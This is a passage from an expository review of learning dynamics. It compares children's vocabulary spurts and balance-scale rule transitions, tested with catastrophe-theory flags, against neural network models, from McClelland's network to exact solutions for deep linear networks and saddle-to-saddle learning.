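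McMurray then had each learned word make the remaining words either easier or harder to learn, and vocabulary growth accelerated in both cases. Mitchell and McMurray later found, in *On Leveraged Learning in Lexical Acquisition and Its Relationship to Acceleration*, that using known words to learn new ones can change the timing and shape of an acceleration but cannot create one.

The second condition is an assumption about words, and it may be false. McMurray defends it by arguing that a word's difficulty is the sum of many roughly independent factors, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Dandurand and Shultz report that Mayor and Plunkett challenged this in 2010. They assumed that all words are equally difficult and that frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word occurs a hundredth as often as the most common. If a child needs to hear every word the same number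 of times, the hundredth word takes a hundred times as long to learn as the first and the two-hundredth takes two hundred times as long, so vocabulary grows in a straight line.

McMurray also ran the model with real word frequencies and still got acceleration, but set each word's difficulty by the logarithm of its frequency. On that scale, each tenfold drop in frequency adds the same amount of time to learning a word. Under Zipf's law, this makes vocabulary grow exponentially. The disagreement is therefore about how much rarity delays learning, which cannot be settled by simulation.

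The model can't rule out a naming insight or any other special process, but it removes acceleration as evidence for one. In an email reproduced in the blog post *Word spurt or gradual acceleration* (2007), McMurray wrote that the model makes no strong prediction about when acceleration occurs, and that its learning rate is much lower after 50 words than after 2,000. The model doesn't explain why parents and researchers notice a change at about 18 months, except that gains stand out in a child who started with no words.

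McMurray expects the same behaviour in any system that learns in parallel. Mathematically, the result holds for a neural network if it learns many separate items at once and few of them are easy. The result concerns only the total number of items learned, so it doesn't show whether the network learns any single item suddenly.

### Rules for any learner

Sampling should be as dense as practical. Adolph and colleagues suggest a coarse survey to find roughly when a skill develops, followed by daily observation that starts well before the apparent onset, because coarse sampling usually places the onset too late. Researchers cannot go back to observe days they missed, so it is safer to record too often and thin out the records later. With a neural network, they can sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training with more frequent saves.

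Researchers should look at each child's growth curve before averaging, because an average can hide sudden gains. If ten children each acquire a skill overnight but in different months, their average rises gradually. When Dandurand and Shultz averaged the curves of their 20 children, the result had two spurts that bore almost no relation to those of any individual child. Frank and colleagues combined eye-tracking data from 2,555 children and found that word recognition improves gradually from 6 months to 6 years. Most of the children who returned for further testing were measured only a few times, so the smooth group trend does not rule out jumps in individuals. For neural networks, the equivalent precaution is to plot the run from each random seed separately.

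Testing a claimed jump also requires a null model, which specifies what the record would look like without one. If a child has fully acquired a skill but shows it on only 95% of days, a 100-day record will have about five misses. Each isolated miss adds two switches, so the record may contain ten switches although nothing is developing. For vocabulary, Ganger and Brent used the quadratic curve as their null model because it resembles the logistic and has the same number of parameters. A logistic that fits better than the quadratic is not enough to establish a jump, since some other smooth curve might fit just as well as the logistic.

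## Testing for true discontinuity on the balance scale, in children and networks

In 1978 Charles Brainerd objected to Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages, arguing that nobody can tell a discontinuity in behaviour from a continuous acceleration (recounted in Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004, *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*). In 1992 van der Maas and Molenaar answered with a model that predicts several signs of a discontinuity besides the jump, called catastrophe flags. Psychologists then looked for these signs in children and in a small neural network that had learned the same task, the closest the two fields have come to running one test on both kinds of learner.

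### The cusp model

The model comes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about how gradual changes in a system's conditions can cause abrupt changes in its state. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, write it as

V(X) = X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX.

X is the behaviour, such as a test score, and a and b are control parameters. The system can rest where the slope of V is zero, so that

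X³ − aX − b = 0.

With a = 1, this is the landscape of the ball that jumps when its valley vanishes. The added parameter a determines whether X can jump. If a is zero or negative, the landscape has one valley and X changes smoothly with b. If a is positive, the landscape has two valleys whenever 27b² is less than 4a³. Raising a from 1 to 2 makes this range of b nearly three times as wide, so the upward and downward jumps move farther apart. On a chart of a against b, the region with two valleys narrows to a cusp at a = 0.

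The same skill can therefore develop gradually under some conditions and suddenly under others. Van der Maas and Molenaar applied the model to conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a narrower glass does not change its amount. Their control parameters were how misleading the glasses look and how much cognitive capacity the child has. When both are high, a child can settle on thinking either that the taller column has more or that the amounts are equal. They called the model preliminary, partly because they found the control parameters hard to choose.

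The physicist Robert Gilmore had derived eight catastrophe flags from the theory. Sudden jumps, bimodality, hysteresis and critical slowing down are four of them. The other four are:

- inaccessibility: hardly any scores fall between the two clusters, because the ball cannot rest on the hill between the valleys;
- divergence: two children who start out nearly alike end up in different valleys as a increases;
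- anomalous variance: behaviour becomes more erratic near the transition;
- divergence of linear response: a small disturbance causes a large swing.

Hysteresis and divergence are much better evidence of a true discontinuity than bimodal scores and apparent jumps. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge that fast continuous growth can also produce the latter two flags, but they regard hysteresis and divergence as unique to catastrophe models. An experimenter can look for hysteresis and divergence only by varying a control parameter, and so has to guess which parameter to vary.

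### The dispute over catastrophe theory

The mathematician René Thom proposed catastrophe theory in the late 1960s. Christopher Zeeman named it and helped make it famous, and a backlash followed. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) argued that many catastrophe models in social science claim to explain behaviour but only restate that discontinuities exist. Their main example was a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman. They had a point, because if a country suddenly goes to war, or a child suddenly starts passing a test, a modeller can always draw a path across the cusp that jumps at the right moment.

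The flags make the cusp model testable. If a cusp describes a child's jump, the child should also fall back at a different point when conditions reverse and become erratic near the jump. An experiment may well find neither. The complaint that the model explains little still stands, because the cusp describes a qualitative change without giving a mechanism for it.

### Rules for the balance scale

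The fullest test of the flags used a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Piaget devised. A child sees a balance scale with equally heavy weights on pegs at various distances from the centre. A pin holds the scale still, and the child predicts which side would fall if someone removed the pin. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights by the distance on each side and compare the products.

Robert Siegler proposed in 1976 that children progress through four rules. With Rule I they compare only the number of weights. With Rule II they also compare distances, but only if the weights are equal. With Rule III they always consider both, and guess if one side has more weights and the other has them farther out. Rule IV is the correct method, which few people use even as adults.

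Problems with equal weights at different distances, called distance items, distinguish Rule I from Rule II. With three weights on the second peg to the left and three on the fourth peg to the right, a child using Rule I says that the scale will balance, while a child using Rule II says that the right side will fall. A child who moves from Rule I to Rule II should therefore go from failing nearly all distance items to passing nearly all of them.

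### A test that goes up and comes back down

Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, gave a paper version of the task to 314 children aged 6 to 10. They reasoned that children use Rule I because they don't notice distance, so making distance more obvious might lead some of them to switch to Rule II.

*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes a hysteresis test of nine distance items with two weights on each side. The left-hand weights stayed on the first peg, while the right-hand weights moved one peg at a time from the second to the sixth and back, so the difference in distance was 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the pattern 000111100 shows hysteresis, because the child starts answering correctly at a difference of 4 but keeps doing so down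 to 3. A child who starts answering correctly and never stops shows a sudden jump. A child who switches up and down at the same difference, as in 000111000, shows a Maxwell pattern, which one would expect from someone who simply sees large differences more easily than small ones.

Children might also change their answers just because they saw one distance item after another. Jansen and van der Maas therefore added a control test of nine distance items in which only the greyness of the weights changed.

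They reported four of the five flags they looked for: bimodality, inaccessibility, sudden jumps and hysteresis. They did not find the fifth, divergence. They had expected children to stick more firmly to their current rule with five weights on each side than with one, but the scores did not differ significantly. They concluded that the transition is discontinuous.

The evidence for two of these flags comes from few children. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) used the original data to count how many children showed each pattern. Seven showed hysteresis, 26 a sudden jump and 11 a Maxwell pattern, compared with 0, 9 and 0 in the control test. About 200 children got every item right or every item wrong, as one would expect if most were not in transition that day. The counts also depend on how the children are classified. In the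 original statistical analysis, which allows for occasional slips, 2.9% of children showed hysteresis and 9.6% a jump, compared with 2.2% and 8.3% in the direct count.

Half of the 26 jumps were also very small, with the child getting only the first item wrong, at a difference of one peg. Only 11 children jumped at a difference of four or five pegs. Of the seven cases of hysteresis, three spanned one peg, three spanned two and one spanned three.

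The control test rules out repetition as the full explanation, but it is a weak check on hysteresis. A child who finds larger differences easier and sometimes makes mistakes will occasionally produce a hysteresis pattern when the distances change, but has no such reason to when they stay the same. The mirror-image pattern, in which the child starts answering correctly at a small difference and stops at a larger one, would be a better comparison because mistakes should produce both patterns about equally often. In Schapiro and McClelland's count, children with the mirror-image pattern would fall into a leftover group of 50.

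Bimodality is much easier to see. In *It's a Catastrophe! Testing dynamics between competing cognitive states*, Visser and Speekenbrink (2014) analysed the answers of 779 people to four distance items. Of these people, 202 got none right, 30 got one, 31 got two, 67 got three and 449 got all four. A model with two groups, one succeeding 95% of the time and the other 5%, fitted far better than one in which the chance of success rises smoothly with age. But the age model is easy to beat, because it assumes that everyone of the same age has the same chance of success. Visser and Speekenbrink call bimodality necessary but not sufficient for a catastrophe model, and the same caution applies to clusters of scores among networks trained from different random seeds.

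### Following children through the change

All these results compare different children on one occasion, so they cannot show how any one child changed over months. Van der Maas and Molenaar put computers in four classrooms and tested 101 children on conservation 11 times in seven months. Twenty-four children showed a sharp increase in correct strategies. When the researchers aligned these 24 records at the moment of change, a step described them very well, and adding a steady upward trend made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because choosing children with sharp increases and aligning their records at the increase favours a step. The sessions were also about three weeks apart on average, so a fast but continuous change could have happened between them.

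Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom (1997), in *Indicators of discontinuous change in the development of analogical reasoning*, tested 80 children aged six to eight on geometric analogies eight times in six months. For example, if a small triangle becomes a large triangle, the child has to draw what a small circle becomes. The researchers found strong evidence of bimodality, weaker evidence of inaccessibility, and sudden jumps among the children who improved. Near the jump, these children temporarily became less consistent and took longer to solve the problems. The researchers interpreted the inconsistency as anomalous variance and the extra time as critical slowing down.

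The slower answers are interesting because a merely fast improvement would not obviously cause them. But nobody disturbed these children and measured their recovery, as researchers did in the finger-movement experiments. A child hesitating between two strategies would also be slow and inconsistent, whether or not a stable state was about to vanish.

A companion paper, *Detecting bimodality in the analogical reasoning performance of elementary school children* (1997), warns that a good fit for two groups does not by itself establish bimodality, because two groups with the same average score but different spreads produce a single peak. In one sample of 222 children, the two groups solved about 11% and 80% of the problems. A model with three groups fitted somewhat better, though its curve still had only two visible peaks.

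### McClelland's network

In 1989 James McClelland trained a small network on the balance scale. It had 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights and each possible distance on either side. These fed four hidden units, two for weight and two for distance, which fed two output units, for "left falls" and "right falls". The training set contained all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one to five distances. McClelland added nine extra copies of every problem with equal distances, so the network had more training on weight than on distance.

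An output for "left falls" above two thirds counts as the answer "left", one below a third counts as "right", and anything in between counts as "balance". Suppose the correct answer to a distance item is "left". As training gradually strengthens the connections for distance, the output rises from about 0.5, and the answer changes from "balance" to "left" when the output passes two thirds. Similar items pass the threshold at similar times, so the scores cluster near zero and near the maximum even though the connections change in small steps.

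Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, replicated McClelland's simulations and applied tests based on catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that networks of this type cannot reproduce the flags in children's data.

Schapiro and McClelland confirmed much of this when they ran the 2001 experiment on the original network. They tested ten networks after each of 56 rounds of training, for a total of 560 test sessions. The scores were bimodal, but the networks showed no hysteresis or sudden jumps, only 91 Maxwell patterns.

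The tests could hardly have found hysteresis in the network. Unlike children, who can change during a test, the network had fixed connections during each test and no randomness, so the same problem always produced the same answer, whether the differences were growing or shrinking. The lack of hysteresis is therefore not evidence about whether the network's learning was continuous.

### Adding noise and attention

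Schapiro and McClelland then made two changes to how the network worked during testing. They added random noise to the input of each unit, so the same problem could produce different answers. They also gave the weight units and the distance units separate "gains", which represent attention. A hidden unit's activation became

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × input)),

where g is the gain. Each gain started at 1, and the network adjusted it after every problem:

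new g = old g + Σ (δ × input).

The sum runs over the two hidden units for that dimension, and δ is each unit's share of the error. The network wasn't given the right answer, so it used its own answer as the target when adjusting the gains. If the two outputs were 0.83 and 0.21, the answer was "left", the target became 1 and 0, and the gains changed to move the outputs closer to those values.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a flag. Suppose a half-trained network gives "left" an output of 0.64 when the left-hand weights are one peg farther out and 0.70 when they are two pegs farther out. It gets the one-peg problem wrong, because 0.64 counts as "balance", and the two-peg problem right. The correct answer raises attention to distance, and the larger differences that follow raise it further. When the one-peg problem returns, the output might be 0.68, and the network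 now gets it right, which counts as a sudden jump. A network that first succeeds at three pegs may still succeed at two when the distance decreases again but fail at one, which counts as hysteresis.

The researchers tested 30 such networks, again after each of 56 rounds of training.

| Test | Sessions | Hysteresis | Sudden jump | Maxwell pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, distance changes | 314 | 7 (2.2%) | 26 (8.3%) | 11 (3.5%) |
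| Children, control | 314 | 0 | 9 (2.9%) | 0 |
| Original network, distance changes | 560 | 0 | 0 | 91 (16.3%) |
| Original network, control | 560 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extended network, distance changes | 1,680 | 34 (2.0%) | 87 (5.2%) | 92 (5.5%) |
| Extended network, control | 1,680 | 1 (0.1%) | 7 (0.4%) | 8 (0.5%) |

The extended network showed the same four flags as the children, and neither showed divergence. Their rates of hysteresis were very close, although the 1,680 network sessions came from only 30 networks and so are not independent, unlike the 314 children.

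The network matches the children less well on large changes. Of the children who scored one on the pretest and improved on the posttest, 31 moved to an intermediate score of two or three, 20 moved straight to four (the score for Rule II), and three moved to five. Those 20 are 6.7% of all the children, while the network made the same move in only 0.4% of its sessions. Five children made a sudden jump at a difference of four pegs, but the network never did. More noise did not produce more of the large moves between pretest and posttest. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have switched abruptly to an explicit rule, but they think most changed gradually.

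### A fast process on top of a slow one

The extended network shows real hysteresis because its answers depend on the problems it has just seen. This dependence comes from its attention, which the researchers reset after every test. But the connections, which hold what the network has learned, did not change during testing and had changed only in small steps during training. A continuous learner can therefore show catastrophe flags if a fast process runs on top of its slow learning.

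The same problem affects the experiment on children. Jansen and van der Maas could change the distance on the page within minutes, but they could not raise and lower a child's general ability to notice distance, which develops over years. Hysteresis in a nine-item test is evidence about how children switch answers during the test. It supports the conclusion that development itself is discontinuous only if we assume that the fast and slow changes follow the same landscape.

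Schapiro and McClelland also let the network change its connections during the test, again using its own answers as targets. This produced hysteresis and sudden jumps too, but the network did worse on the posttest than on the pretest. It had developed a bias towards one side of the scale, and the correct side had switched. So these flags can appear while a learner is getting worse.

Researchers can thus use the catastrophe flags to test neural networks too, provided they know what can change between one item and the next. A network with fixed connections and no memory of earlier items cannot show hysteresis, however suddenly it learned. To look for hysteresis in learning, researchers have to change a condition of training and then reverse it, as some grokking experiments do.

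### The case for rules

The best evidence against a passing shift of attention comes from Jansen and colleagues' 2007 study of 420 children. Almost half of the Rule I users who saw distance items with growing differences moved to Rule II, whether or not they saw the correct answers, compared with 6% in a control group that got no feedback. Across all the groups, 35 children moved from Rule I to Rule II, and 29 of them were still using Rule II two weeks later. The 2009 network cannot explain this as it stands, because any gain from testing disappears when its attention resets.

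Lasting change does not have to be abrupt, though. Of the 86 children still using Rule I on the posttest, 24 had moved to Rule II by two weeks later. Some children may have kept thinking about the problems or come across similar ones, and a network that kept learning between tests might also improve.

Supporters of rules also argue that networks make different mistakes from people. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007) trained networks that add hidden units as they learn. They sorted the answers with latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of learners with similar patterns of right and wrong answers. The networks acquired some of the rules that people use, but they never learned to multiply weight by distance, and they acquired rules that no one had seen in humans. This criticism concerned earlier networks and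 appeared two years before Schapiro and McClelland's model.

In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) replied that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable groups that are hard to interpret. In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007) answered with new simulations in which the method reliably detected small groups. They also pointed out that networks have trouble with the simplest problems, in which both sides are identical.

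Schapiro and McClelland also object that the method assumes from the start that learners fall into separate groups. They show how much its results depend on the analyst's choices. The 2001 analysis defined the groups separately for the pretest and the posttest, and the share of Rule II users appeared to fall from 39% to 32% even though scores had improved. When the pretest definitions were used for both tests, the share rose from 39% to 50%.

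The rule-based program in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, 2003) can also produce the flags. It uses distance only if the difference is noticeable enough, and each use makes distance easier to retrieve the next time. According to Schapiro and McClelland, a small boost to retrieval leads to a Maxwell pattern, a medium one to hysteresis and a large one to a sudden jump. Both models explain hysteresis by a short-term carry-over from one problem to the next, so finding hysteresis does not show which model is right. The main difference is that Schapiro and McClelland simulated the slow learning and compared how often each pattern occurred with its frequency in children, whereas van Rijn and colleagues built in the developmental changes and did not make that comparison.

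### Networks with real bifurcations

Some networks do have discontinuities of the kind the cusp describes. Raijmakers and Molenaar studied networks whose units excite and inhibit one another in loops, unlike McClelland's, where signals travel only from input to output. In one model of growing nerve cells, the connections strengthen gradually as the cells' branches extend, and at a certain strength the average activity jumps because the network's resting state has disappeared, as the ball's valley did.

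Raijmakers and Molenaar found similar bifurcations in a network that sorts patterns into categories. Gradually changing how far the inhibitory connections reach altered how many category units could stay active at once. If only one unit can stay active, each category has its own unit, but if several can, the network can spread a category over many units. The mathematics of the cusp can therefore apply exactly to a neural network, but here the researchers chose the reach of the connections and kept it fixed while the network learned.

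## Solvable models in which smooth training gives sudden steps

The networks that Raijmakers and Molenaar studied jumped when the researchers changed a network property by hand. A network can also improve in sudden steps when only its weights change. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed this in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for deep linear networks, which are simple enough for the researchers to have solved their training equations exactly. With an exact solution, researchers can see what causes the steps instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve.

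### Two layers that multiply

A deep linear network multiplies its input by two or more layers of weights and does nothing else to it. With two layers, the output is

y = W₂W₁x,

where x is the list of input numbers and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Most networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as tanh, which levels off when its input is large. Without one, two layers can compute only what a single layer could. They learn quite differently, however, because training adjusts each layer separately.

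Such a network can learn only how its inputs correlate with the correct outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits these correlations into independent patterns, or features. Suppose the input names an animal or plant and the output lists its properties. One feature contrasts animals with plants, linking the canary and the salmon with moving, and the oak and the rose with having roots. Each feature has a strength s, which is larger when the feature accounts for more of the data.

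Let p be how strongly the first layer carries a feature and q how strongly the second does. The output then contains the feature with strength a = pq, and training should bring a up to s. The error is (s − pq)²/2, and gradient descent in very small steps gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq),

with time in units set by the learning rate. Each layer changes at a speed proportional to the other layer's weight, so if both weights start near zero, neither moves much at first. The difference p² − q² never changes during training, so weights that start small are nearly equal by the time they have grown. Setting p = q gives

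da/dt = p(dq/dt) + q(dp/dt) = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

Dividing by a(s − a) and integrating from the starting strength a₀ shows that ln[a/(s − a)] increases at a steady rate of 2s. Solving for a gives an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

The feature reaches half its final strength when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

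For a to go from 10% to 90% of s, the ratio a/(s − a) has to grow from 1/9 to 9. This takes time ln(81)/(2s) = ln(9)/s, whatever a₀ was.

| Strength s | Starting strength a₀ | Half-rise time | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 2.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 2.20 |

When s = 1, reducing the initial value of *a* by a factor of 1,000 doubles the wait before the rise but doesn't change the rise itself. On a graph of the whole run, the step therefore looks about twice as steep, and still smaller initial values can make it look arbitrarily abrupt, even though *a* follows one smooth equation throughout. This is an example of Brainerd's point that continuous acceleration can pass for a discontinuity.

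If one network learns both features from a starting value of 0.001, its loss falls from 5 to about 0.5 around time 1.33, and to nearly zero around time 3.45. The loss stays fairly flat between the two drops for about 0.7 time units, or about 3 time units with the smaller starting value.

The waiting and the steps come from multiplying two small numbers, so they don't occur with a single layer, where each feature follows db/dt = s − b. Each feature then improves fastest at the start and gets halfway at time ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it is strong or weak.

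Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulated networks that learned 1,000 properties of 32 items. It was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with random starting weights and for a network with tanh units, though they warn that the tanh result probably depends on the task.

### A ball that starts on a hilltop

If w is the common value of p and q, then dw/dt = w(s − w²). For s = 1, this is the equation of the ball in the two-valley landscape with its control parameter at zero. The ball jumped when the valley it was resting in vanished, but the network starts near the top of the hill, where the ground is almost level. It moves slowly at first, speeds up as the slope steepens, and comes to rest in a valley that was already there, without crossing a barrier. The two valleys, at w = 1 and w = −1, give the same output, since (−1) × (−1) = 1.

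In the full space of weights, the hilltop is a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training slows near this point because the slope is close to zero, so the loss plateaus above its minimum. Two-layer linear networks have saddle points but no local minima worse than the global minimum in which training could get stuck.

The model therefore shows an apparent jump, which is one of the catastrophe flags, but no hysteresis. If an experimenter raised and lowered s slowly, a would follow it in both directions, and if s changed quickly, a would follow with some lag. A small disturbance on the plateau would grow, whereas in critical slowing down it would fade slowly. Doubling a on the plateau, for example, brings the half-rise forward by ln(2)/(2s). Bimodal scores among random seeds are also unlikely, because two starting strengths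 have to differ 81-fold to shift the curve by the width of its own rise. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) showed that barriers and hysteresis do arise in linear networks with at least three layers of weights if training also penalises large weights.

In the linear network, the rate of learning is 2a(s − a), which is exactly a quadratic. A quadratic is also the null model in Ganger and Brent's test for a vocabulary spurt in children, so their test would correctly class even the steepest of these steps as growth without a spurt.

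### The same solution applied to children's concepts

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used the solution to explain several findings about how children's concepts develop, including that children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

Saxe and colleagues use a small dataset with four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties: one that all four share, one for the animals, one for the plants, and one unique to each item. The strengths of its features are √7, √3, 1 and 1, apart from a common scale factor. From a start of 0.001, the network is halfway to learning what all four items have in common at time 1.49, to separating animals from plants at 2.15, and to separating canary from salmon and oak from rose at 3.45. They also derived the same broad-to-fine order for data from a process that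 imitates evolution, in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally mutate.

Children also say things that nobody can have taught them, such as that worms have bones. The network makes comparable errors between steps. When it has learned only what the four items have in common, it gives "a salmon can fly" a value of about 0.25, because one of the four items flies. Learning to separate animals from plants pushes the value towards 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. The value returns to zero only when the network separates the canary from the salmon. From a start of 0.001, the steps overlap, so the value peaks at about 0.38. A single-layer network never makes this error, because each of its values moves steadily towards the correct one.

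Young children extend a new fact to more things than older children do. In the model, a new fact about one item spreads more to another item the more similarly the middle of the network responds to the two. If the network learns a new fact about canaries when it has learned only what all four items share, the fact spreads fully to the salmon and the oak. Once the network has separated animals from plants, the fact still spreads fully to the salmon but only 21% to the oak. At the end of training, it spreads 37% to the salmon and 14% to the oak.

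The mathematics is exact for the network, but Saxe and colleagues describe the match with children's development as qualitative. They trained the network on artificial data, did not estimate s from what children see or hear, and did not fit the timing of any child's progress. As evidence that children's concepts reorganise abruptly, they cite Inhelder and Piaget, and Siegler's 1976 study of the balance scale, but researchers dispute whether children's progress on that task is abrupt.

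Saxe and colleagues could also choose the data. People learn and use names like "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin", whereas the broadest category always has the advantage in the evolutionary data. Saxe and colleagues note that this preference appears in naming tasks at later ages, so it need not contradict the broad-to-fine order in infants. They also show that the middle level can have the advantage if middle-level categories in the data have very little similarity to one another. Real categories may well be structured that way, but until someone measures this, the model can accommodate either order.

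### From saddle to saddle in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks can rarely be solved exactly, but they have some of the same geometry. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) proved two general facts about the units in a layer. A unit may be a single artificial neuron or a larger component, such as an attention head, which lets a language model relate one word to another.

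- Wherever a narrow network would stop learning, a wider one has a matching point at which it would stop too. A network with 100 units can reproduce the best one-unit solution by silencing or duplicating units, and the slope of its loss there is still zero. For the wide network this point is usually a saddle.
- Two units with identical weights receive identical updates and so stay identical. As long as they do, the network behaves as though it had one unit fewer.

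These facts allow a network to learn in stages, which is called saddle-to-saddle learning. The network stalls near the best solution available to one unit until a second unit breaks away. The loss then drops as the network approaches the best two-unit solution, where it may stall again. The two theorems hold for any training data, but they prove only that such a path exists, not that training will follow it. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that in typical two-layer networks, every restriction of this kind that holds for all data comes from symmetries of the design.

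Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why training might stay near the path. In linear networks, strong features in the data outgrow weak ones, as in the 2013 solution. In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's incoming weights, units with larger starting weights outgrow the others. Growth there resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the smaller has only reached about 0.009 when the larger reaches 1, at time 999, so the larger unit's lead has grown from 11% to more than a hundredfold. Units therefore grow one at a time, even if all the features are equally strong.

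The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, and simulations confirmed them. Adding units barely changed the learning curves of linear networks, but it shortened the plateaus of a simplified form of attention, because with more units the largest starting values lie closer together. Making all the features equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus with attention. These differences are more useful to an experimenter than the shape of the curve because they can be used to find out which mechanism caused a step.

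The analysis of training covers only two-layer networks with small starting weights, and parts of it are informal. For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues rely on simulations and a conjecture. They also expect exceptions, such as two-layer tanh networks, which probably do not learn from saddle to saddle in general.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how networks leave the first saddle when their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. They proved that along the best escape route, one pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other pattern, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16. They suggest, but do not prove, that a series of saddles follows.

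In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) relate the time a network takes to learn which inputs matter to the "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs it must combine at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those already found, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d² for leaps of 1 or 2 and as d³ for a leap of 3. With 100 inputs, d² is 10,000 and d³ is 1,000,000. If so, learning a simpler part of a task first can greatly shorten the time needed to learn the rest. They proved a version of this for some functions, in two-layer networks with normally distributed random inputs, and found that training in these networks moves from one saddle point of the loss to the next.

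### How long the first plateau lasts

More layers can make the wait much longer. In a two-layer linear network, each weight w initially grows at a rate of sw. In a three-layer network the rate is sw², because it depends on the product of the other two weights, which are both small. Growing from 0.01 to about 1 takes roughly 4.6/s time units with two layers and 100/s with three.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds in deep nonlinear networks with smooth units such as tanh. What matters is how many layers start small, not how many there are altogether. Suppose the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. Let Γ be the strength of the straight-line correlation between the inputs and the target. The wait is then proportional to

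- 1/Γ if r = 1;
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2;
- 1/(Γε^(r−2)) if r is 3 or more.

Making ε ten times smaller hardly affects the wait for r = 1 and adds a fixed amount for r = 2. It multiplies the wait by 10 for r = 3 and by 100 for r = 4.

Rawal and DeWeese ran simulations with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted one unknown constant at a single starting scale, then closely predicted the waits at the other scales. The predictions also held when the inputs were real images (handwritten digits and small colour photographs). When they rotated two parts of the target so that the parts' correlations with the inputs increasingly cancelled, Γ fell and the wait grew correspondingly.

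The theorem covers only the first escape from the saddle, in networks that output a single number. As these networks escape, they start learning the parts of the target together, not one after another. This is consistent with the staged learning in Zhang and colleagues' networks, because a linear network with one output has only one feature to learn. The theorem also requires Γ to be positive. If the correct answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on, neither switch alone correlates with the answer, so Γ is zero and the formula gives no waiting time.

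### Starting weights, optimisers and data in practice

The longest plateaus in these models come from very small starting weights, which people who train networks usually try to avoid. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues found a way to shorten training by using random starting matrices that preserve the size of a signal. With these, the number of training steps for a deep linear network no longer grew with depth. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, larger random starting weights made the plateaus shorter and less distinct, and they conclude that networks with large random weights at the start generally do not learn in these stages. If a network with ordinary starting weights suddenly gains an ability, researchers therefore need separate evidence that it had been near a saddle.

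Most of the proofs also assume infinitely small steps without noise. Rawal and DeWeese's predictions held up in simulations with ordinary SGD, but Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) found in *Stochastic Collapse* that noise pulls networks towards simpler configurations, sometimes strongly enough to make the region around a saddle attracting. A plateau would then be closer to an attractor in the dynamic systems sense than it is in the noiseless equations. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), random steps of finite size can also erase traces of the starting weights that noiseless training might preserve, which matters because the formulas for the wait depend on those weights.

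Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which take relatively larger steps for weights whose recent slopes have been small. Slopes near a saddle are tiny, so an adaptive optimiser might leave it much sooner than plain gradient descent would, and the formulas for how long training stays near the saddle do not apply.

Zhang and colleagues analysed linear attention, which omits the step that turns a language model's attention scores into proportions. Even in this simpler model, the number of sudden drops in loss on the same task depends on how the weights are arranged. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates earlier results on two versions of linear attention. If a single matrix determines how strongly each item attends to every other, the loss drops sharply once. If two matrices determine this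 together, the network passes a series of saddles and learns one feature at each.

Natural text also contains far more features than these models do, with strengths that probably vary without clear gaps. Many small steps would then overlap, so the total loss could fall smoothly even if the network learned each feature in a separate step, like each word in McMurray's model. A researcher would have to test one ability at a time to see such a step.

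## Grokking experiments and whether they show a phase transition

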